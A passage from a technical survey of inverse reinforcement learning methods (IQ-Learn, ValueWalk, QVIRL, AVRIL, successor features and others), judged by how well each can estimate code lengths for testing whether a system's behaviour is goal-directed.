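For long runs, v can be very large. If each step multiplies the term by an independent random factor with a relative variance of 0.1, then v for 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 13,800. Reducing the bias to 0.1 nats would take about 69,000 runs. A sampling policy close to the soft-optimal one makes v much smaller, so guided cost learning keeps improving its policy.

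An observer who stops training the policy early and uses it to estimate log Z without importance sampling will also overstate the gain. The estimate is the policy's average total reward plus its entropy, which is less than log Z unless the policy is soft-optimal.

Fitting the reward makes the problem worse, because gradient descent on the estimated code length moves towards rewards for which Z is underestimated. If none of the sampled runs resembles a recorded run, raising the reward of the recorded run shortens its estimated code without changing the estimate of Z, so the reward can rise without limit. *Guided Cost Learning* reports that with small batches the objective often became unbounded unless the recorded runs were included in the samples. Including them requires an estimate of how likely the system was to produce them, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel obtained by fitting a Gaussian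 distribution. If that estimate is wrong, Z can be overestimated or underestimated.

### Starting from the system's own states

Adversarial training still has to search for good behaviour under a changing reward, and the search can take exponentially long. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a tree of choices. The system goes left at every level, and each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else. A learner that discovers rewards only by trying paths may have to visit every leaf. A binary tree with 20 levels has about a million leaves, and one with 40 has about a trillion. (The result limits learning by trial. An observer with a map of the tree and the formula for the reward could go straight to the right leaf.)

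The record shows which states the system visits, and Swamy and colleagues use this to shorten the search. They start each practice run at a random point on a recorded path, try one random action and follow the current policy to the end. The number of steps needed in each round is then at most proportional to

$$\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{N_\pi N_u}{\delta}$$

where T is the number of levels, |A| the number of actions, N_π the number of policies under consideration, N_u the number of candidate rewards, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. Going from 20 levels to 40 multiplies this bound by about 16, but it multiplies the number of leaves by a million.

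The faster search can make the final policy less reliable. An early mistake can take the policy into states it never encountered in training, so its total error can grow with T² instead of T. The practical version, FILTER, therefore mixes recorded starting points with ordinary ones. In tests on simulated robots and mazes, it found good policies faster than standard adversarial training in four of five environments. FILTER took half of its starting points from the record in the walking tasks and all of them in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

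A physical robot can't start halfway through a backflip, so other methods use the record without resetting the system. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, Wu and Choudhury (2024) add recorded transitions to the policy's training data and use the system's recorded next action when estimating the value of a state. On four simulated robots, this cut the number of rounds needed to reach 70 per cent of the system's performance from 126 to 7 in the best case and from 245 to 115 in the worst.

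In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) make the planner assign very low value to actions missing from its data. In a maze, their method reached 97 per cent of the system's performance, while the comparison method reached 21 per cent.

### Testing a goal with a restricted search

These shortcuts suit imitation, where the aim is a policy that does as well as the system. Swamy and colleagues prove that the policy need only match the system's performance under each reward tried during training, even if some other policy would do much better. To test a goal, the observer has to know what that better policy would do, because the test compares the system's behavior with that of something that pursues the goal well.

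Suppose a system goes left at all ten levels of a binary tree. An observer tests two possible goals, the leftmost leaf and the rightmost leaf, allowing a 5 per cent chance of a slip at each move. The table gives the code length of the ten moves in nats, without the cost of naming the goal:

| Goal | Full planner | Pessimistic planner using only the record |
|---|---|---|
| Leftmost leaf | 0.51 | 0.51 |
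| Rightmost leaf | 9.23 | 0.51 |

A full planner with the rightmost leaf as its goal predicts a right turn at the first level. The system's left turn there takes 3.00 nats to encode, and the remaining nine turns take 0.69 nats each because the goal can no longer be reached. The pessimistic planner has no data on right turns, so it gives them the lowest possible value and predicts left turns whatever the goal. The goal the system is heading away from therefore fits its behaviour as well as the one it is heading towards.

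Wu and colleagues justify the low values on the grounds that the adversarial reward is chosen to favour the recorded behaviour. This reasoning does not apply to a goal the observer has picked in advance. Their full method also learns from the policy's own practice runs, which can correct the values, but only in the states those runs visit.

Expert bootstrapping has a milder version of the same problem. In the form Wu and Choudhury derive, the value estimate for a recorded state contains an extra ln 2 once training has converged. With β at 1 and little discounting, the policy would prefer a recorded state to an equally good unrecorded one by at least about two to one, even if the reward were zero everywhere. The observer would then measure some compression from a reward that describes no goal.

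Using recorded starting states has a similar effect in a deep tree, because practice runs that begin on the left-hand path will almost never find the rightmost leaf. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) treats choosing starting states as choosing which policies to search. For a learner that can't copy the system exactly, it recommends starting states that cover those visited by the best policy the learner can achieve. An observer testing a goal would need starting states that cover those visited by the best policy for that goal, and finding them generally requires planning.

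## Inferring action values first and rewards second

Planning turns a reward into action values, and it accounts for most of the computation in the methods described so far. The reverse calculation is much easier. An observer who already has the action values can rearrange the Bellman equation to get the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

The reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of the best next action. The observer can therefore search over tables of action values and calculate the rewards from each table without planning.

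### The inverse Bellman step

Suppose an object moves left or right along a chain of three cells. A move left from cell 1 leaves it where it is, and the run ends when it reaches cell 3. The reward is 1 for arriving at cell 3 and 0 for any other move, and γ is 0.9. Value iteration takes three sweeps to find the four action values, while the inverse step recovers the four rewards in one pass:

| Move | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 | Recovered reward |
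|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Right from cell 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 |
| Left from cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 |

The inverse pass takes about as much computation as one planning sweep. Planning took 149 sweeps on the 10 by 10 grid with a discount factor of 0.95, so the inverse pass takes about 1/149 as much computation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that soft value iteration has the same guaranteed rate of convergence as standard value iteration, so this comparison also holds for soft-optimal policies.

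Every table of numbers is the correct set of action values for exactly one reward. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proves this for soft action values. For example, if the observer lowers the value of moving right from cell 1 to 0.5, the best move there becomes left. This one change alters three rewards. The inverse step now gives a reward of −0.4 for moving right from cell 1 and 0.081 for each move left. An object with this reward does best to stay in cell 1 for ever, collecting 0.081 at every step.

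The step works on one state at a time, so an observer with a neural network for the action values can apply the step to only the states in the record. Recovering the whole reward still requires going through every state, which is impossible in the grid with 40 doors.

### Rewards that fit without planning

The unrestricted AIRL discriminator learns an action-matching reward, the log-probability of each action. This reward fits any behaviour and can be found without planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gets it by training a classifier to predict the system's actions. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so this reward gives every state a soft value of log 1, or 0, and satisfies the soft Bellman equation.

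*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves the same result. The other rewards that fit equally well differ from this one by c(s) − γE[c(s′)], where c is any function of the state. This difference is similar to the terms with h in AIRL.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* picks one reward from this family by adding a condition, such as an average reward of zero over the actions in each state. The observer then has to evaluate one fixed policy, a linear problem that is easier than finding the best policy. For the mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the log-probabilities are −0.22 and −1.61, and the condition turns them into rewards of 0.69 and −0.69. The condition makes the answer unique, but the reward it picks may take as many bits to describe as the policy.

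### One network for the policy and the reward

IQ-Learn fits a single network for the soft action values, so it needs no adversarial training. The soft-optimal policy follows directly from these values, and the inverse step gives the reward. One version learns only from recordings and penalises large rewards. It minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) - V(s)\big] + \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

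where V(s) is the state value from soft value iteration, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the averages run over recorded moves. The first term is the average code length of a move, because Q − V is its log-probability. The second term is proportional to the average squared reward. The total therefore resembles a two-part code in which larger rewards take more bits to specify.

The penalty can be wrong when actions have uncertain results. Suppose an action with no immediate reward leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. With γ at 0.9, the action is worth 4.5. An observer who calculates the reward from a single recorded next state gets either 4.5 or −4.5. These values average to the correct reward of 0, but their squares average 20.25, so the penalty includes chance in the environment as part of the goal. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under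 Overparameterization* (2025) makes a related criticism, that IQ-Learn's rewards are not very accurate because the method does not strictly enforce the Bellman equation.

Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on simulated robots, using one recorded run for each. On a humanoid robot, its policy scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the original system and 233 for GAIL. On a one-legged robot, the fitted rewards correlated at 0.99 with the true ones. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted rewards depend on how the environment works, so they may not transfer to a different one.

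### Sampling many rewards

IQ-Learn returns one reward, but the exact score requires a sum over all rewards. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning comes closer to that sum. It starts with a prior probability distribution over rewards and uses the record to update it to a posterior.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. At each step, PolicyWalk proposes a small change to the current reward. It always accepts the new reward if its posterior probability is higher. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's. In the long run, the algorithm visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability.

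Each proposed reward needs a new set of action values. PolicyWalk saves some work by keeping the best policy for the current reward. If that policy is also best for the proposed reward, the new values follow from linear equations. If not, the algorithm runs policy iteration from the old policy, which usually takes only a few rounds. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior over suitably small rewards, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states. But a large environment still requires many plans, and each takes longer to compute.

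*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, an algorithm that proposes action values instead of rewards. It uses the action values to calculate the probability of the recorded moves, then works backwards from them to the reward and looks up that reward's prior probability. These steps are all differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses the gradient to propose large changes that it is still likely to accept.

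To separate the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also tested PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table gives the seconds of computation per effective sample, meaning the time needed for as much information as one independent draw from the posterior:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
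| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times faster than PolicyWalk. A factor of about 13 comes from the better sampling method, and the remaining factor of 24 comes from working with action values. On the nine-state grid, the samples from the two methods did not differ significantly.

ValueWalk is still slow when a neural network represents the action values. On three standard control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft), it took between 2 and 19 hours, even though its networks had at most two layers of 24 units. AVRIL, which approximates the posterior, took between one and five minutes, but ValueWalk needed fewer recorded runs to match the original system's performance.

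### What samples leave out

The observer must correct a prior over rewards before applying it to action values. In the three-cell chain, if the best policy is to stay in cell 1, raising the reward for staying by 0.01 raises the value of staying by 0.1. A range of rewards therefore corresponds to a range of action values ten times as wide, so the probability density must be a tenth as high. ValueWalk makes this correction with the determinant of a matrix that has one row for each state-action pair. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting the correction made no significant difference to their samples.

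Leaving out the determinant can change a code length substantially. In the chain, it could make the code too short by up to 2.3 nats (the logarithm of 10). On a grid of 100 cells where the best move everywhere is to stay put, the error would be 230 nats.

Samples from the posterior also do not directly give the code length of the agent description. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a reward is its prior probability times the probability it gives the record, divided by the total probability of the record under all rewards. The code length is minus the logarithm of this total. PolicyWalk and ValueWalk never calculate the total, because it cancels out of the ratios of posterior probabilities they use. An observer could estimate it by thermodynamic integration, which runs the sampler repeatedly while increasing the influence of the record in stages from zero to full strength, but this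 would multiply the computing time by the number of stages.

### An upper bound on the code length

The observer can avoid calculating the total by choosing a distribution q over rewards that is easy to work with. For any such q,

$$L_{\text{agent}} \le \mathbb{E}_{u \sim q}\big[-\log \pi_u(\text{actions})\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, w)$$

where w is the prior. The first term is the average code length of the actions for rewards drawn from q. The second is the KL divergence of q from the prior, which grows as q becomes more specific. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain that the right-hand side is the length of an actual code, the variational code, and that it equals the exact length only if q is the posterior.

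Variational inference adjusts q to make this quantity as small as possible. Its usual objective, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), is the negative of the variational code length, so any variational method can in principle estimate a code length (*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, 2020). An imperfect q makes the agent description too long, so the observer understates the compression gain.

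The variational bound can be far too high. Blier and Ollivier used neural networks to compress the labels of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Without a model, the labels take 199,000 bits. The best variational code took 22,200 bits, while a code that used a network trained on earlier batches of labels to predict the next batch took 4,100. They conclude that variational methods give surprisingly poor bounds for deep networks, even though these methods are designed to minimise the bound.

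### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the variational bound. Minimising it directly would require computing the action values for every reward drawn from q and how those values change with q. They note that training a network to plan for one reward can take hours, and that the observer would have to repeat this thousands of times.

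Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, instead trains one network for the action values alongside another for the distribution over rewards. A further term in the objective, weighted by an adjustable λ, encourages the reward implied by the action values to be likely under that distribution. AVRIL therefore needs no inner loop and can learn from recordings alone. They used it to infer what doctors were aiming for when putting intensive-care patients on ventilators.

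AVRIL uses a single set of action values for all the rewards in the distribution, so its objective is no longer a bound on the code length. This also makes the distribution too narrow, since the rewards have to match that one set. In a three-by-three grid where the standard deviations should have been between 40 and 64, they were below 0.2 in five of the nine states. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced almost all of them to nearly zero, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

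### QVIRL and averaging inside the logarithm

QVIRL, the method that Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present, keeps a distribution over the action values themselves. A network gives the mean and standard deviation of each action value and the correlations between them, which together define a Gaussian distribution. The inverse step then gives an approximately Gaussian distribution over rewards. (The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian that has nearly the same mean and variance.) Training minimises

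$$-\sum_t \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, w)$$

Here the average over q is inside the logarithm, whereas in the variational bound it is outside, so the loss can be smaller than the exact code length. Bajgar and colleagues call the loss "ELBO-like".

Suppose an object makes one move, to the right. An observer considers two goals with equal prior probability. The east balloon gives the move probability 0.9, and the west balloon gives it 0.1. The probability of the move is then 0.5, and its exact code length is 0.69 nats. The table compares the two formulas for different choices of q:

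| Probability that q gives to the east balloon | Average outside the logarithm (nats) | Average inside the logarithm (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the average outside, the lowest value is 0.69 nats, reached at the posterior, where the east balloon has probability 0.9. With the average inside, the lowest value is 0.49 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61. By symmetry, a move to the left would also get 0.61. These probabilities sum to more than 1, so by the Kraft inequality no code could have these lengths.

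The error can grow as the record gets longer. If the object makes five moves right and then five moves left, neither goal fits well, and the exact code length is 12.0 nats. If q gives the two goals equal probability, QVIRL's formula gives 6.9 nats, because it averages over the goals again at every move, as if the object could pick a new goal each time.

At the true posterior, the variational bound equals the exact code length, and moving the averages inside the logarithms can only lower the bound. The minimum of the loss over all distributions is therefore never above the exact length. But QVIRL considers only Gaussian distributions, which can raise the minimum if the true posterior isn't among them, so the observer can't tell in advance whether the result is too high or too low. In continuous environments, QVIRL also multiplies the divergence by an adjustable weight and calculates it over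 a batch of sampled states, so the loss is not a number of nats.

In a small environment, an observer could recover the guarantee by using QVIRL only to find q. The observer would draw tables of action values from q and average the code length of the record over them. The observer would also use these tables to estimate the divergence, with the exact inverse step and ValueWalk's determinant. With enough draws, this gives an upper bound on the code length without any planning. In a large environment, the determinant would take too much computation, because its matrix has a row for every state and action.

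### Tests of QVIRL

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random 8 by 8 grids, with five recorded runs of up to five steps on each. They used samples from ValueWalk as the reference for the true posterior. For each state, a method's 90 per cent interval should contain the true reward about 90 per cent of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it 90.1 per cent of the time, ValueWalk's 88.8 per cent and AVRIL's 52.1 per cent.

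They also planned for the average reward that each method inferred. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, the resulting policies scored 75.4 for ValueWalk, 70.8 for QVIRL and −22.2 for AVRIL.

QVIRL took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core, except on two Atari games that it learned from the pixels on the screen. Pong took about 90 minutes on a graphics processor and Space Invaders about seven hours. For each game, the methods learned from 20 recorded runs. The table gives the score of the learned policy and the average code length of the original player's actions in runs that the methods had not seen:

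| Method | Pong score | Pong code length (nats) | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders code length (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 14.81 | 597 | 18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 12.43 | 740 | 8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 8.79 | 658 | 18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 2.09 | 701 | 5.19 |

IQ-Learn has the highest scores in both games, but its code for Pong is about six times as long as QVIRL's. A policy can play well and still give very low probabilities to some of the original player's moves. QVIRL probably avoids the lowest probabilities because it averages over its uncertainty about the action values.

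Even QVIRL compresses poorly. Both games normally have six actions, so guessing uniformly at random takes ln 6, or 1.79 nats, per action. If the figures in the table are averages per action, as their size suggests, none of the methods compresses the new runs.

### The device description and the prior

These methods calculate at most one side of the compression gain. Behavioural cloning is the closest to a device description in the tests, because it maps screens to actions without using a reward. On Pong its code is 12.7 nats per action longer than QVIRL's, but this doesn't show that the player has a goal, because blind guessing gives an even shorter code than QVIRL. To show that, the observer would need a device description that compresses well, and would have to count the bits needed to specify it.

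The priors are a more serious problem, because they don't measure how simple a reward is. ValueWalk's grid test used an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero for each state, and QVIRL and AVRIL also use Gaussian priors. With such a prior, the probability density of a reward depends only on the sum of its squared values. For example, the prior gives the same density to a reward of 1 for one cell of the nine-by-nine grid and 0 for the rest as it does to an arbitrary pattern of 1/9 and −1/9 over all 81 cells, because the squares add up to 1 in both cases. But specifying the pattern takes 81 bits, compared with 6.3 for singling out one cell.

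Ramachandran and Amir observe that many real problems have negligible rewards in most states, and they suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior for them. A Laplacian prior depends on the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which is 1 for the single cell and 9 for the pattern, so it does favour the single cell. But it would also penalise a reward for standing on any black square of a chessboard, because that reward is spread over many cells, even though it takes only a few words to describe.

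If an observer replaced these priors with the length-based weights of the mixture code, the search over action values would stop working well. Almost every small change to a table of action values produces a complicated reward, as the change to one number in the three-cell chain did, so nearly all the tables that ValueWalk proposed would have almost no prior weight. To find the few tables that belong to short rewards, the observer would have to start from those rewards and calculate their action values by planning.

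## Sampled rewards, learned classifiers and learned planners

An observer who starts from a list of rewards can avoid planning separately for each one by planning only for a random sample, or by using a network trained on many planning problems to approximate solutions to new ones.

### Averaging over random rewards

The simplest estimate of the sum over rewards comes from drawing n rewards at random, each with probability w_u, solving the planning problem for each, and averaging the probabilities that the resulting policies give to the record:

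$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_{u_i}(\text{actions}), \qquad u_i \sim w$$

Each term's expected value is the mixture's total probability for the record, so the estimate is unbiased for any n. By Jensen's inequality, however, the average of the code length −log₂ P̂ is at least the exact code length, so on average the observer overestimates the length of the agent description and underestimates the compression gain. The sampled estimate of Z in guided cost learning had the opposite effect, because a larger Z makes the code longer, while a larger P̂ makes it shorter.

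Suppose a goal that takes 20 bits to name gives each of 100 recorded moves probability 0.95, and every other goal gives each move probability 1/4. The exact code length is 20 bits for the goal plus 7.4 for the moves, or 27.4 bits. An observer who draws 1,000 rewards will miss the right one about 1,048 times out of 1,049, estimate 200 bits, and conclude that the system has no goal. In the remaining case the estimate is 17.4 bits, ten bits too short. The average estimate is 199.8 bits.

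A 20-bit goal comes up once in 2²⁰ draws on average, or about a million. After that many draws, there is still a 37 per cent chance that it hasn't appeared, and reducing this chance to 5 per cent takes 3.1 million draws. At 6 million operations per plan, a million draws on the 10 by 10 grid take about an hour and three quarters. With 20 doors, each plan takes about a minute, so a million draws take two years.

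For a goal like this, listing the candidate rewards is better than sampling them. By the Kraft inequality, at most 2²⁰ rewards can have names of 20 bits or fewer, so the observer could plan for all of them with the same amount of work as sampling and be certain of including the right one. Sampling is useful when many rewards fit. If the rewards that predict the record well hold 1 per cent of the total weight, a few hundred draws will almost certainly include at least one of them.

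A short code length from plain sampling is still good evidence. The probability estimate is unbiased and never negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance that the code length is at least k bits too short is at most 2^(−k). An observer therefore has little reason to blame the sampling if the agent description comes out 20 bits shorter than the device description, but learns much less if there is no gain.

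### Calling a planner for each goal

When the list of goals is short, the observer can use a planner that looks only for a route from the system's actual starting point, and never fills in a table of all states. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner introduced this approach, called plan recognition as planning, in 2009, and gave a probabilistic version in 2010. For each goal, the probabilistic version calls an ordinary planner twice. One call finds the cost c₁ of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other finds the cost c₂ of the cheapest plan that departs from them. The probability of the observations given the goal is then

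$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,(c_2-c_1)\big)}$$

Suppose the object in the nine-by-nine grid moves right from the centre. The shortest plan for the east balloon takes four moves if it starts this way and six if it doesn't. With β = 1, the move has probability 0.88 if the goal is the east balloon. For the north balloon, the shortest plan takes six moves if it starts by moving right and four if it doesn't, so the probability is 0.12.

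This formula ranks goals, but its logarithm is not a code length. There are 70 shortest routes from the centre of the grid to the top right corner, each with four moves right and four moves up. Whichever one the object takes, the shortest alternative is just as long, so the formula gives the route probability ½. The 70 probabilities add up to 35, but the Kraft inequality allows a total of at most 1, so no code can have the implied lengths. Specifying one of 70 routes takes 6.1 bits, while the formula implies 1. An observer who used the formula to calculate the compression gain would credit the goal with choices that it doesn't determine.

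### Proposing likely goals

A million draws are necessary only because the observer draws without looking at the record. If the observer uses the record to propose goals, drawing each reward u with probability q(u), the estimate becomes

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_{u_i}\,\pi_{u_i}(\text{actions})}{q(u_i)}$$

Dividing by q(u) is the same correction that guided cost learning applies to sampled runs. In the example with the 20-bit goal, suppose each draw from q has a one in 50 chance of being the right goal. If that goal comes up once in 50 draws, the estimated code length is 27.4 bits, which is the exact value, and the observer has made 50 plans instead of a million. The estimate is still too long on average, and the sum omits any goal that has no chance of being drawn from q.

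*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses proposed goals to model how people guess other people's goals. In its task, Block Words, a player stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word of three to eight letters, and an observer tries to guess the word early. The blocks in each of the 16 scenarios can spell between 145 and 807 words. A model of letter sequences suggests words that would complete a partly built tower, and a planner then checks whether the moves so far make sense for each suggestion. For example, when the stack reads "ink", the letter model may suggest "pink". If the player then puts the T on top of the P, "pink" loses most of its weight, because that move would be wasteful for someone spelling it.

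The planner also takes little compute, because it searches only a limited number of steps ahead at each move. Exact inference takes work proportional to G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B is the search budget and T is the number of moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use between 2 and 50 samples instead of all G goals, and report accuracy similar to that of exact inference over every word.

Checking proposals by planning matters most when the proposals are poor. With ten samples from a model that completes a randomly chosen tower, the proposals alone gave the true word an average probability of 0.072, and reweighting them with the planner raised it to 0.156. The method also matched the guesses of 100 participants better than exact inference did, partly because the proposals sometimes contain the same mistakes people make. Those mistakes are a disadvantage for an observer who wants the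 exact score.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could rely on letter statistics because people know what words look like. An observer of an unfamiliar system may have no such statistics. Proposals trained on human goals would tend to miss an alien goal, even a simple one.

### Reusing solved rewards

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, avoid new plans by interpolating between old ones. They assume a library of m recorded actions from systems whose rewards are known. To estimate how likely a state-action pair is under a new reward R, they look at what the systems with similar rewards did:

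$$\hat p(s,a \mid R) = \frac{\sum_{j} K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\,K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_{j} K'(R,R_j)}$$

K and K′ are kernels, functions whose values shrink as their two arguments move apart. A library entry gets a large weight if its reward resembles R and its state and action resemble the recorded ones. Sampling rewards from the posterior then requires no planning. Mandyam and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true likelihood as the library grows, provided its rewards cover the space well enough.

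Covering the space is difficult when the reward has a separate number for each cell. The distance between two such rewards is Euclidean, so any two single-cell goals are √2 apart, whether the cells are neighbours or at opposite corners. The kernel therefore can't use the fact that neighbouring goals call for similar moves. On a 5 by 5 grid, the average reward that Mandyam and colleagues inferred was highest in the correct corner but wrong in some other cells.

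They get better results by describing rewards with a few features. On a 10 by 10 grid, they used a cell's two coordinates as features and recovered the sign and relative size of both weights. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. Their method found rewards at least as good as AVRIL's when the new task had fewer than 1,000 recorded actions.

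The observer would have to fix two problems before using this estimate in a code. Mandyam and colleagues note that it isn't normalised, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. It also gives the joint probability of a state and an action, while the agent and device descriptions encode only the actions. Dividing the estimate by its sum over the actions available in the state fixes both problems. The estimate would still be smoothed, which usually makes the code too long because smoothing mixes in the behaviour of systems with different goals.

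### Training a classifier on solved problems

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera plan for many random rewards in advance and train a classifier on the results, so that judging a new policy requires no planning. They generate policies in three ways. Uniform policy sampling picks a random action in every state. Uniform reward sampling gives every transition a random reward between −1 and 1 and finds an optimal policy for those rewards. Uniform sparsity sampling gives random rewards to only some transitions, as a rough substitute for preferring simple goals.

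They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it by one of the methods that use rewards, divided by the probability of getting it at random. Neither probability is easy to calculate directly, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. Suppose half the training policies come from rewards and half are random. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability p that policy π came from a reward is

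$$p = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{reward}) + P(\pi \mid \text{random})} \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random})} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is a compression gain for the complete policy, with random choice as the device description. For example, a classifier output of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9, or a gain of 3.2 bits. In an environment with ten states and four actions, listing a policy takes 20 bits, so the gain can't exceed 20 bits.

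Xu and Rivera tested the idea on 10,000 random decision processes of that size, with a discount factor of 0.9. Actions were deterministic, and every state had an action that led back to the same state. They solved half of the processes and gave the other half random policies. The feature that best distinguished the two kinds of policy was whether a policy stayed in the same state, followed by the number of states reachable from those it visited and the time it took to enter a loop. Policies that came from rewards stayed in the same state less often and kept more states within reach. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression.

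A classifier given only such features can't calculate the ratio for the whole policy. It will give a high rating to a random policy that happens to avoid staying put, and may give a low one to an optimal policy that goes straight to a good state and stays there. The classifiers also failed to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, the comparison meant to reflect how simple the goal is. Environments with less structure were harder too. When Xu and Rivera randomised the transition probabilities and solved one environment for 10,000 rewards, the most common optimal policy appeared at most three times, so optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones.

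Xu and Rivera also tried a larger environment, a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and a graph neural network learned to distinguish the two groups. But when they changed 70 to 80 actions in other taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings stayed about the same. They call their generalisation tests in this environment inconclusive.

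For language models, they varied the sparsity of the training signal instead of the reward. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. One version learned from every token of each text and another from a single random token. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activations and applied it to models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. It rated models trained on one token as the most sparse, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all of them. The classifier therefore detects something about how a model was trained, but using it to infer goals relies on an analogy between a sparse training signal and a sparse reward.

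Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not identify the goal, because it outputs a single number for the whole class of rewards. It also compares rewards only with random choice. The policy "always go up" can be described as a device in only two bits, but it is extremely unlikely under random choice, so its ratio could be high if it suits many rewards. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that uniform policy sampling only roughly approximates the device mixture of Orseau and colleagues.

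### Successor features

A trained planner keeps the goal explicit, because it takes a reward as an input and returns action values for that reward. Schaul and colleagues proposed the earliest version, the universal value function approximator, in 2015. It is a single network that takes a state and a goal as inputs. If the goal is given as a target state, however, the network cannot represent a goal such as "reach either balloon but avoid the wall".

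Successor features allow a wider range of goals. Although the values of the best policies for different rewards don't add, the values of one fixed policy do. If the reward is a weighted sum of features φ with weights w, the action values of policy π are the same weighted sum of the features that π is going to collect:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

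Peter Dayan introduced the idea for states in 1993, and Barreto and colleagues extended it to features in 2017 (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026). The observer computes ψ once for each policy and can then evaluate that policy under any weights with one inner product.

Suppose the nine-by-nine grid has one feature per balloon, and the library contains four policies, each heading for a different balloon. The new goal rewards both the east and the west balloon, and the run ends when the object reaches either one. After a move right from the centre, the east policy yields 0.729 and the west policy 0.590. The higher figure, 0.729, is the correct action value, and finding it doesn't require a new plan. This step, called generalised policy improvement, produces a policy at least as good as every policy in the library. That policy can be much worse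 than the best possible one if the new goal requires something that no policy in the library does.

Universal successor features replace the library with a network that takes the weights as an input. To test a reward, the observer uses linear regression to find the weighted sum of features closest to it, then gets the policy for those weights from the network. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) explains that, with perfect training, this policy is optimal if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features. For any other reward, the network gives the policy for the closest weighted sum.

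### Forward-backward representations

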